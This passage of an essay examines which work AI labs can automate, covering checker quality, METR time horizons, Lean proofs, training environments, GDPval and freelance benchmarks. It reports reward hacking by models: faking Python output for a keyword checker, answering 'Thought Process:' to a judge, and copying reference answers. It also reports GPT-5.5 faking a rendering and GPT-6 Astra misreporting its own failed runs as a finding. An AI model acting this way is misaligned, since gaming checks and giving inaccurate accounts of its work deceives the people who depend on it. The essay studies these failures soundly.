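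The worst case was a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write what looked like Python code and then make up the output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with a correct checker, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. A checker that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" did less harm, because a model can add that word and still do the sum correctly. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker's error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly, and that a model could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first.

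The checkers that researchers use can accept wrong work. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software errors. That is closer to a worst case than to the normal rate, but reinforcement learning also searches for whatever scores well. Programs that check the final answer to a maths problem tend to make the less harmful mistake of rejecting right answers. In one comparison, such a program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. In another study, a model trained against a language-model judge learned to answer with little more than the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted.

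The same arithmetic applies after training. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines letting a model retry until its answer passes a check. If a model is right on 2% of its attempts, the first repair to pass the invoice tests would be wrong 71% of the time, no matter how many attempts the user paid for.

### Comparing progress across fields

If Wei and Karpathy are right, fields where a computer can easily check the work should be well ahead of the others. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compares fields by "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers nine benchmarks. In software, maths contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six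 months. For operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. In self-driving, which METR measured from Tesla data, the horizon was doubling only about every 20 months.

Karpathy's conditions explain the case of self-driving well, since a car on a public road can't start again after a crash. They explain computer use less well. A program can often check whether a model has changed the right setting or filled in the right form, but models were about two years behind their level in software. One likely reason is that they perceived the screen poorly. On one of the benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures. But models were improving at computer use about as fast as at software, so the gap came more from a late start than from slow learning.

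METR's comparison has the same weakness as Wei's list of solved benchmarks, because nearly all of its tasks are easy to score. METR gives this as a reason to expect models to do better on them than on real work. METR (2026) later argued that labs can turn anything a program can grade into a training environment, which makes it hard to build a test that doesn't overstate what models can do elsewhere. Models are also approaching the limit of what the measure can reliably capture. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

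METR found no significant link between what a job paid and whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. METR found this surprising and had no explanation. The result suggests that price can make work more attractive to automate even if it doesn't predict how hard the work will be for a model.

A much larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), had different results. It collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. The raters had worked in the relevant jobs and judged whether a manager would accept the output without edits, with no checking by a program. The table gives the results for four of the 22 job families, averaged over 41 models of different ages and sizes.

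| Job family | Output usable without edits | Average time a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

Legal work ranks last of the 22 job families, as verifier's law would suggest, but computer and mathematical work is also near the bottom, partly because its tasks are longer. Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in task length lowers the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points, so length would explain roughly five of the eight points between computer work and office support. Even after that adjustment, computer work isn't ahead. Newer models also improved by similar amounts in most job families, whereas verifier's law implies that they should have improved faster at computer work.

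This is good evidence that models can be useful even where a program can't check the answer, but it is weaker evidence about automation. The models were given all the information in the prompt and had to answer in no more than 700 words, without opening files or running programs. The computer row therefore measures writing about software more than repairing it, and practice with tests should help most with repairs. Ratings can also be too high in fields where mistakes are hard to see. A flawed contract clause, unlike code that a developer can run, may look right until it fails in court.

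### The case of mathematics

The best evidence for Wei's and Karpathy's arguments now comes from mathematics. In the programming language Lean, people or models can write a proof as a series of very small steps, and a program then checks each step. A nearly correct proof gets no credit, but otherwise the check meets Wei's conditions about as well as anything could.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, roughly 9% of the approximately 4,000 it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calculates that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

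Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He released the proof as Lean code, without a paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is about 17 million lines long (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), and Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No referee could read a proof that long, but the Lean community confirmed it in one day and declared "full confidence" in it, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

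Wages can't explain why labs have worked on pure mathematics. Very few people earn a living by proving theorems, so the value formula would put it close to the bottom of a lab's list. Labs may have wanted the publicity, or hoped that mathematical reasoning would be useful elsewhere, but they could want the same from philosophy or history, where nothing comparable has happened. This difference is at least consistent with the idea that it matters whether a computer can check the work.

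OpenAI's announcement doesn't prove that automatic checking caused the results. It covers how much computing the model used on each problem but not how the company trained the model, and more than half of the results had no complete Lean proof. Lean also checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. That was simple for the Riemann hypothesis, which already had an accepted formal version, but harder for some of the less famous problems. As Torres points out, the checks also don't explain the proof, and most mathematicians don't yet know why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

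AI is also making more of mathematics checkable. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to take experts years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a team of AI agents at Anthropic translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and that by November the company had cut this to 30 hours. Labs therefore have some control over how easily a field's work can be checked.

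### Data, money and skills that carry over

Software and mathematics have advantages besides being easy to check, including plentiful training data. Programmers publish huge amounts of code and discuss their mistakes in public, while law firms and hospitals keep most of their documents private. Models might be good at software mainly because they have seen so much of it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that on MirrorCode, a benchmark that involves rebuilding large programs from scratch, models did nearly as well in programming languages with few available examples as in those with many. This counts against the simplest version of that explanation. But the models may have learned general programming from the common languages first, so data could still explain why they are better at software than at law.

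Investment may also explain the fast progress in software. The *time horizon* on METR's software tasks grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, according to *METR Time Horizons*, which links the change to growing spending on reinforcement learning and expects a slowdown once that spending can no longer grow so fast. Software also has one of the largest wage bills, so labs had good reason to invest in it. However, the effect of investment is hard to separate from the effect of checking, because spending more on reinforcement learning only helps if something can score the extra attempts. A lab with a fixed budget therefore gets more practice from software than from law. Investment probably explains much of the pace in software, but labs probably invested there in large part because the work is cheap to check.

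Wei's and Karpathy's forecasts would weaken most if skills carried over from work that a computer can check to work that it can't. If practice on software and mathematics taught models to plan, notice errors and persist with problems in general, they would also get better at writing contracts and care plans, even without a checker for those tasks. Epoch AI points out that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which could reflect a general ability or labs buying training data for every field at once. Models have also improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret. Labs are unlikely to have trained them on it, so some skill does carry over. Epoch AI considers it an open question how far this extends to work that is hard to check. The broad gains that Mertens and colleagues found could come from skills carrying over, or from the ordinary text that every model learns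 from before reinforcement learning.

None of these comparisons holds data and spending constant while varying only how easily the work can be checked, so nobody can say how much of the lead each factor explains. So far, easy checking looks more important for long or very difficult tasks, where a model needs a lot of practice, than for producing a page of acceptable text. AI developers don't seem to be relying on skills to carry over from software to other fields by themselves. Gupta and Joshi describe how developers are using rubrics and model judges to extend reinforcement learning to medicine, science and writing, which would hardly be worth the effort if practice on software were enough.

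## How labs pay to make other work measurable

Programmers write tests for their own purposes, so a lab that trains a model on software gets much of the checking for free. Most other professions have no equivalent. A bank has no program that can judge a junior analyst's spreadsheet, so a senior banker reviews it and sends it back with corrections. To train a model on that kind of work, a lab has to pay people to turn the senior banker's judgement into something a computer can apply thousands of times.

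Labs usually want a training environment, a simulated workplace with tasks, tools and a checker. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for Epoch AI. Their examples include copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, a financial data service. In the Excel copy, a model might have to summarise revenue by region, and the checker compares its table with a reference solution.

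### A buyout spreadsheet, step by step

OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers working on an effort code-named Project Mercury, according to the Bloomberg report *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025). They earned $150 an hour to write instructions in simple terms and build the matching financial models in Excel, about one a week. A reviewer commented on each, and the banker fixed any problems before the work went into OpenAI's systems. El Chmouri doesn't describe how OpenAI scores its AI models on this work, so the example below is invented, but it follows the steps that people in the business describe.

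Suppose a buyer wants a chain of bakeries that makes $10 million a year in profit. The price is ten times that, or $100 million. The buyer would borrow $60 million, put in $40 million of its own money and sell the chain after five years. It wants to know whether it would earn 20% a year on its $40 million.

A former banker collects the documents, changes any confidential details, writes the request and builds the spreadsheet herself. The current owner forecasts that profit will reach $13 million in the fifth year, so the chain would then sell for $130 million. By that time the bakeries' earnings have cut the debt to $30 million, which leaves the buyer with $100 million. The yearly return is

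$$\left(\frac{100}{40}\right)^{1/5} - 1 \approx 20.1\%$$

The banker then writes a rubric and gives each criterion a number of points.

| Criterion | Points | How the lab scores it |
|---|---|---|
| The return is within 0.1 points of 20.1% | 30 | A program reads the cell |
| Debt repayments match the cash available each year | 25 | A program compares the two rows |
| Changing one assumption updates the whole sheet | 20 | A program changes a cell and recalculates |
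| A covering note explains the main risks | 15 | A model reads the note |
| The layout follows the bank's conventions | 10 | A model looks at an image of the sheet |

The lab puts the documents into its copy of Excel and lets the model try the assignment many times. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a second expert may have to try it without seeing the answer. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the lab may replace the task with a harder one.

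Somebody also has to look for ways the model could cheat, such as finding the reference spreadsheet in a folder and copying it. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said this problem, known as reward hacking, was their main concern about quality, and that making a checker robust takes many rounds of revision.

Paying an expert to score every attempt would cost even more here than for a contract clause. Experts in OpenAI's GDPval test took an average of 109 minutes to assess one piece of work. At the bankers' rate of $150 an hour, scoring 64 attempts at a single assignment would cost more than $17,000.

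If nobody can write a reliable rubric, the lab can still train the model to imitate the banker's finished spreadsheet. Barber and Denain report that this is more practical when good examples are easy to produce but a dependable checker is hard to build. The model learns from the expert's work but gets no feedback on its own attempts.

### What the rubric leaves out

Suppose the leases on the two busiest bakeries run out next year. An experienced banker would ask about leases before trusting the owner's forecast. If the chain loses those shops and profit reaches only $11 million, it will sell for $110 million. Even if the buyer repays the debt on schedule, it will be left with $80 million, and its return will fall to about 15% a year. A model could still score 100 by copying the owner's forecast into a spreadsheet without errors.

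A rubric covers only the problems its author foresaw in one assignment, so the banker can add a criterion about leases only if she thinks of it. But part of a senior banker's job is to notice problems that nobody has listed. A lab can hope that thousands of assignments with different hidden problems will teach a model to look for such problems in general. Whether that works is the main uncertainty about this approach.

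Adding up points can also hide how serious a mistake is. An attempt that gets only the return wrong scores 70. So does one that gets the return, the debt and the note right but has an ugly layout and typed-in numbers where there should be formulas. A banker could tidy up the second in an hour but couldn't trust the first. The lab can fix this by giving no credit to any attempt with the wrong return, provided the expert can say in advance which mistakes make an attempt unusable.

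### Prices, budgets and pay

Barber and Denain collected typical prices from the people they interviewed and from earlier reports.

| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task with its checker | $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract with a lab | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

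Suppliers charge four to five times as much if the lab wants to be the only customer. Palazzolo reports in *'Reinforcement Learning Gym' Startup, Buoyed by Labs' Appetite For Training Data* that investors have valued Fleet, a two-year-old company that sells copies of popular apps, at $750 million. Labs also build environments themselves, which saves them the supplier's margin and keeps their priorities secret.

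The total budgets are less certain. The news site ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. But *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic was paying suppliers of coding and computer-use environments only tens of millions of dollars a year. It expected this to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still be less than $500 million. The two Anthropic figures aren't directly comparable, because Wing VC counts only some suppliers and The Information described a discussion rather than a purchase. Wing VC's estimate is probably the better guide to what Anthropic was paying in 2025.

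Computing costs labs far more than either. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. They also cite an estimate by Mechanize that a lab spends around $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. A lab that saves $1,000 by buying a badly made task could therefore waste more than that on computing.

The experts' pay has risen as labs have needed more advanced knowledge. According to ForkLog, early projects needed only a student's knowledge, but labs now recruit experienced professionals, including people from NASA. At Labelbox, which supplies experts to OpenAI and other labs, about a fifth of contractors earn more than $90 an hour, slightly above the average pay of a US lawyer, and nearly a tenth earn more than $120. ForkLog expected rates for the best experts to reach $150 to $250 within 18 months. Project Mercury's contractors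 had worked at firms such as Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and KKR, though some were still studying for an MBA. To join, they had to pass an interview with a chatbot, a test on financial statements and a modelling test.

Money doesn't remove every obstacle. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and controlling quality was hard. A researcher worried about how to stop contractors from using a language model to do the work, which would defeat the purpose.

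Labs are now buying more environments for routine office work, such as filing expenses, updating customer records and making slides. A founder who expected demand for these environments to grow rapidly explained that "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Finance fits both criteria well. OpenAI announced a product for research, modelling and client-ready materials in *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* on September 10, 2026, about 11 months after Bloomberg's report on Project Mercury. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the bankers' work fed into the product.

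### GDPval and the choice of occupations

OpenAI also paid experts to build GDPval, and chose its occupations partly for their economic size. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they selected the five or so mostly digital occupations with the largest wage bills. GPT-4o labeled each occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a combined $3 trillion a year.

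Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own work into the test's 1,320 tasks, which take an expert an average of about seven hours each. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. The experts could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

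In the first results, from October 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The experts judged its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of cases. GPT-5.4's March 2026 score of 83%, which Tawil reported, was a large improvement in a few months.

Some of a GDPval score reflects presentation. GPT-5 lost to professionals mainly because of formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted it to convert its pages to images and inspect them, among other checks, its win rate rose by five percentage points, although the prompt added no knowledge of law or finance. But clients do care about presentation, and the gain shows how quickly a lab can fix a fault once somebody has measured it.

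The test also gives the model all the information it needs, which real assignments rarely do. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or talking to other people, such as a banker calling the bakery's owner to ask about the leases.

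Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) object to choosing occupations by their share of the economy. In *GDPx*, a rival benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from fields where the best models earn a high return. They therefore test chip design, quantitative trading, law and eight other fields, and leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored only 12% when they released the benchmark. In a later update, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) add that a top model such as Claude Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Their criticism is fair if GDPval is used as a guide to where labs will earn money, since an occupation's total wages don't show how much customers would pay for a slightly better model.

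### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

A model can score well on tasks that a lab designed and still fail to satisfy a customer. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests models on real freelance projects, including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered and judge whether a client would accept it as at least equally good.

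In October 2025, the best agent's work passed on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better models were only part of the reason for this increase, because the Center also gave the newer ones stronger supporting software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

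GPT-5.5 passed only 6.3% of the freelance projects, while the earlier GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals on 83% of the GDPval tasks. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference to the content and context of the tasks. Many GDPval tasks involve documents and spreadsheets, while many of the freelance projects need specialist design software and visual judgment. Neither score can be taken as the share of remote work that AI can do.

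The Center's attempt to replace its human evaluators is more worrying for labs that rely on model judges. The Center built an automated judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. It adjusted the judge until it passed about 3% of the work of four older models, about the same share as human evaluators had passed. It then tried the judge on work from two newer models.

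| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it would be useful for tracking progress. But its scores became too high as the work began to look better. In one project, a client wanted realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of the room, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which current AI models do poorly. If a lab used such a judge in training, the model being trained could learn to fake pictures for a higher score.

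### Would enough data automate any office job?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas argued for buying data. He said existing algorithms could take over office jobs without further improvement, "provided you have enough of the right kinds of data". He thought collecting this data was "trivially worthwhile" compared with the salaries at stake. His colleague Trenton Bricken agreed, even if people had to spoon-feed every task to the model. *Predictions by Anthropic Researchers* (2025), a blog post, added a conclusion Douglas hadn't stated, that if labs can solve any white-collar task they put their resources into, the order in which they automate tasks depends on how much each would pay.

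Douglas is almost certainly right about the money. Suppose a lab bought 10,000 legal tasks at $2,000 each and spent $2,400 on computing for each. It would spend $44 million in total, or about 0.03% of what US lawyers earn in a year. Even a hundred times as many tasks would bring the total to only about 3%.

This arithmetic makes the blog's conclusion less convincing. If training would pay for itself in almost any large occupation, the size of the wage bill matters less than how soon a lab can get good tasks and reliable checkers, which are much easier to get in some fields than in others. Douglas said that models get good at software engineering "by default", while scientific research would take extra effort. So labs probably choose which fields to consider based on payoff, and measurability strongly influences which of those fields they can automate first.

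It is harder to tell whether enough data would make models good at this work. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance projects in just over a year is good evidence that models can improve quickly at work that no program can check. SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI used the same underlying model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from the later stages of training. Neither shows how much of the improvement came from rubrics, since better vision, longer working time and practice on software could all have helped.

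Epoch AI's tests of its own work are less encouraging. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from their office and scored the results by the standards they set for employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but a person who handed in the same work would have had to revise it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text-length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard.

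Epoch AI is only one research organisation and its work is unusual, so these results may not apply to a bank or a law firm. They do match the weakness in the bakery example, since the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and they now partly automate that task.

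The labs may not have collected the right data yet, but defending Douglas's claim that way makes it as hard to disprove as Wei's verifier's law. A fairer test would be to train two copies of a model, include thousands of banking assignments in only one copy's training, and have banks judge both on new work.

Douglas's idea of good data goes well beyond rubrics. He suggested rewarding a model for results in the world, such as whether a website stays up, whether people like it and whether it makes money. These results would reveal mistakes that no expert had listed. But the buyer of the bakeries would wait five years to learn its return, and if the return is poor, a recession might be to blame. Records of old deals with known outcomes could shorten the wait, if banks were willing to share them. Douglas accepts a similar limit in biology, where progress depends partly on how fast cells grow.

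Having too few examples could also limit automation. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow progress but probably not stop it from accelerating. Even if that is right, a delay of several years in only some occupations would change the order in which AI automates them.

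A model that has learned a task, such as filling in a tax return, may still be far from doing it reliably. In 2025 Douglas doubted that a model would be able to do people's taxes by itself, with a high degree of trust, within a year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* now includes a demonstration of filling in a Form 1040, the standard US income tax return. But Douglas was asking what percentage a model would get wrong if it did everyone's taxes in America, and one completed form isn't enough to estimate that.

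## How customers decide which work to hand over

Anyone who lets a model fill in a tax return has to check the form or accept the risk that it is wrong. A company that buys AI faces the same choice with every task it hands over, so a low price isn't enough to make the sale. Restrepo's cost rule assumes that the machine's output is as good as the worker's, so a customer buying AI has to add the cost of checking and of any mistakes that get through. Handing over a task saves money when

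$$S > P + C + pL$$

Here $S$ is the pay saved, $P$ is the price of the AI, and $C$ is the checking cost, which is the time and money a person needs to judge whether the output is good enough to use. The term $p$ is the share of jobs that contain an error the check misses, and $L$ is the average loss from such an error.

### A software fix and a contract

A professional who earns $80 an hour costs $160 for a two-hour task. The table applies the rule to two such tasks, using invented figures.

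| | Software fix | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Pay saved | $160 | $160 |
| Price of the AI | $5 | $5 |
| Checking | $13 (10 minutes) | $120 (90 minutes) |
| Expected loss from missed errors | $10 (2% of $500) | $100 (2% of $5,000) |
| Total cost of using AI | $28 | $225 |

The AI costs the same in both columns, and its errors get past the check equally often. But tests do much of the checking for the software fix, while a lawyer has to read the whole contract, and a missed error in the contract costs ten times as much. Using AI saves the company about $132 on each software fix but adds $65 to the cost of each contract, so the company should hand over the fix and leave the contract with the lawyer.

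A cheaper model wouldn't change the decision about the contract, which would cost $220 even if the AI were free. To win that work, a lab has to make its model's drafts quicker to check or less likely to contain hidden mistakes. The total would fall to $145 if checking took 30 minutes, or to $150 if only 0.5% of contracts had a missed error. Either improvement would make AI slightly cheaper than the lawyer.

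The rule doesn't account for lawyers' mistakes. If a lawyer working alone would also leave a $5,000 error in 2% of contracts, doing the work by hand costs $260 once those errors are included, and the company should use the AI. The AI becomes the better choice once the lawyer's error rate passes 1.3%. Few companies are likely to know that rate, so some may reject AI for mistakes they would never notice in their own staff's work.

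The rule also leaves out drafts that fail the check. Raters in Mertens and colleagues' study thought that about half of AI's legal output needed edits. If half the drafts were so poor that the lawyer had to start again, the average cost of the contract would rise by $80 to $305. The same failure rate would raise the cost of the software fix to only $108, still well below $160.

In practice, a customer often has to guess how many errors it will miss. If 2% of contracts contain such an error, there is a 36% chance that a trial of 50 will contain none. The normal check doesn't find these errors, so to count them somebody would also have to review each contract a second time or wait for disputes. $L$ includes only losses that the company bears, so the company may ignore a mistake that harms somebody else.

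Employees of AI companies seem to roughly follow this rule. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people about how they use Claude. They tended to hand over work that was easy to verify, low-stakes or boring. The first two traits correspond to a low checking cost and a small loss, but the formula doesn't include boredom.

Checking can become expensive even when each output is quick to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their AI agents produce. At $80 an hour, 20 hours of reading would cost $1,600 a week per employee. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents, which suggests many no longer try to read it all.

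### Imas on jobs with few tasks

The rule applies to one task at a time, but a company usually has to buy software, connect it to existing systems and train its staff before it can hand over any tasks. The economist Alex Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that this fixed cost gives companies the strongest reason to automate jobs that consist of only a few tasks, because they save a whole salary only when they automate the whole job.

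In his example, automating one task costs $10 million. Suppose 200 people do the job, and each costs the company $80,000 a year. If this is the only task that still needs a person, automating it saves $16 million a year and pays for itself in under eight months. If it is one of 20 equally long tasks, automating it frees 5% of each person's time. At best, the company could then manage with 190 people and save $800,000 a year, so it would take more than 12 years to recover the $10 million. The company would save even less if the 200 people worked in different places and couldn't take over one another's tasks.

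Imas's main examples are truck driving and warehouse work. About three million Americans drive trucks, and on long-haul routes other people usually do the loading and planning, so the driver does little besides drive. Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run driverless trucks on a limited set of routes. Some companies outside the United States run "dark warehouses", which operate around the clock with almost nobody inside. Imas adds that firms are much more likely to automate when labour becomes more expensive.

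He contrasts these jobs with management consulting, which he divides into at least seven or eight tasks, and with medicine. US regulators have approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology, and 66% of doctors use at least one AI tool, but these tools mostly help doctors rather than replace them.

This evidence is consistent with his argument but doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tasks. Truck drivers' combined wages are also large, which would attract investors anyway. Many radiology tools recognise only one kind of abnormality, so a hospital couldn't replace a radiologist with one. The effect of labour costs shows that incentives matter, but it would also appear in jobs with many tasks.

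Counting the tasks in a job is also hard. O*NET lists 28 for a bookkeeping clerk, and somebody could split truck driving into inspecting the brakes, securing the load, driving and keeping records. Imas's argument depends on whether the employer still needs a person after automating the main task. If a driver has to be in the cab to deal with a burst tyre, the company still pays the driver.

One reader of Imas's essay warned that if companies wait until AI can do nearly all of a job, workers may see little change for years and then lose their jobs almost at once. The reader summed up the message to office workers as "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". This could happen if the fixed cost stays high. But software companies can pay much of that cost once and spread it over thousands of customers, which would make it worthwhile to automate single tasks much earlier.

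Partial automation can also pay without saving any salaries. Imas relies on a model from Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation*. Its name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a worker divides $h$ hours equally among $n$ tasks and produces $a$ units of quality per hour. The value of the job's output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together, so one bad result spoils the rest. If software takes over $k$ tasks and does each with quality $\theta$, the worker has more time for the others, and output rises when

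$$\theta^k \left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k} > \left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^n$$

In a 40-hour job with four tasks, a worker who spends ten hours on each task does each at a quality of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, so it is also 1. If software takes over one task at quality $\theta$, the worker can spend over 13 hours on each of the other three and raise their quality to about 1.33. Output becomes $\theta \times (4/3)^3$, or about $2.37\,\theta$. It rises by 19% even if the software is only half as good as the worker was at that task.

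That is probably too optimistic, because the model assumes that quality keeps rising in proportion to the time spent. A lawyer who spends a third longer on a contract is unlikely to make it a third better. But the model explains why a company might pay for AI that does only part of a job, particularly if it wants to produce more rather than employ fewer people. Software development involves many tasks, and companies bought AI for it early. Imas's argument is therefore a better guide to where companies will try to eliminate jobs than to where they will first use AI. Customer service is closer to the kind of job he has in mind, and call centre employment has started to fall.

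### What 58 companies automated

For Anthropic's *Working with AI*, published on November 23, 2026, its researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, asking what they had automated. The interviews were anonymous and face to face, according to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026). The companies included new AI startups, manufacturers more than a century old, hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and publishers.

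Most customers were not mainly trying to save on salaries. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), breaks down the uses for which interviewees described a clear benefit. In 55% of these, the company produced more, improved its products or created new ones, and in 19% it cut costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, mostly by relieving them of dull work, and 1% gave them more rest.

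Two companies had eliminated jobs through automation and laid people off. Two-thirds had reduced their hiring because of AI, either by not replacing people who left or by growing without adding staff. Six startups estimated that they would need, on average, four times as many people without AI.

Contractors were affected sooner. Nine companies had cut outside contracts for work such as software development, customer service and legal services, and one financial firm had dropped more than 100 overseas data and development contractors. This fits Imas's reasoning, because a contract often covers a narrow set of tasks at a known price, and a company that ends it saves the whole amount without laying off its own employees.

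Some managers chose a process to automate and told their staff to use the new system. One company introduced an AI tool for approving documents, hoping to double each reviewer's output and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90%. Some reviewers could finish a document in two minutes, but others still took more than ten. Managers thought the AI was good enough, but they struggled to persuade people to handle twice as many documents for the same job, and considered offering gift cards as an incentive.

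The checking cost $C$ in the buyer's rule varied about fivefold between people using the same tool. Some of the slower reviewers may have been more careful, in which case hurrying them would lower $C$ but raise $p$. Huxiu's account doesn't include error rates for either group, so we can't tell whether the company would have gained from faster approvals.

Projects like this also depend on the experts they might replace, who have to write the instructions, design the process and judge the AI's work. One employee compared helping with such a project to building his own coffin. Five of the 58 companies had dismissed employees who firmly refused to use AI, but a company can't easily dismiss the only people who know how the work should be done.

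Other projects failed because of costs that nobody had counted at the start:

- A law firm's head of operations planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI, but a commercial one cost only $30 to $100 a month, and nobody at the firm could maintain a home-made version.
- An equipment manufacturer found that AI could easily translate its product's screens into ten languages. It dropped the idea because it had no support staff who spoke them.
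- Another law firm went back to its old process after employees objected to a new system, according to Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), in *AI系統做得出來卻推不動* (2026).

These cases suggest that building a tool has become the easy part. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, used Claude to write software that monitors filtration rates. Faisal reports that of about 100 examples of AI-built software that the researchers could classify, 80% automated tasks people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets or chasing documents. If an employee can automate one small task in an afternoon, the company doesn't have to wait until it can automate a whole job. But somebody still has to maintain the software, and the inspector may not be able to.

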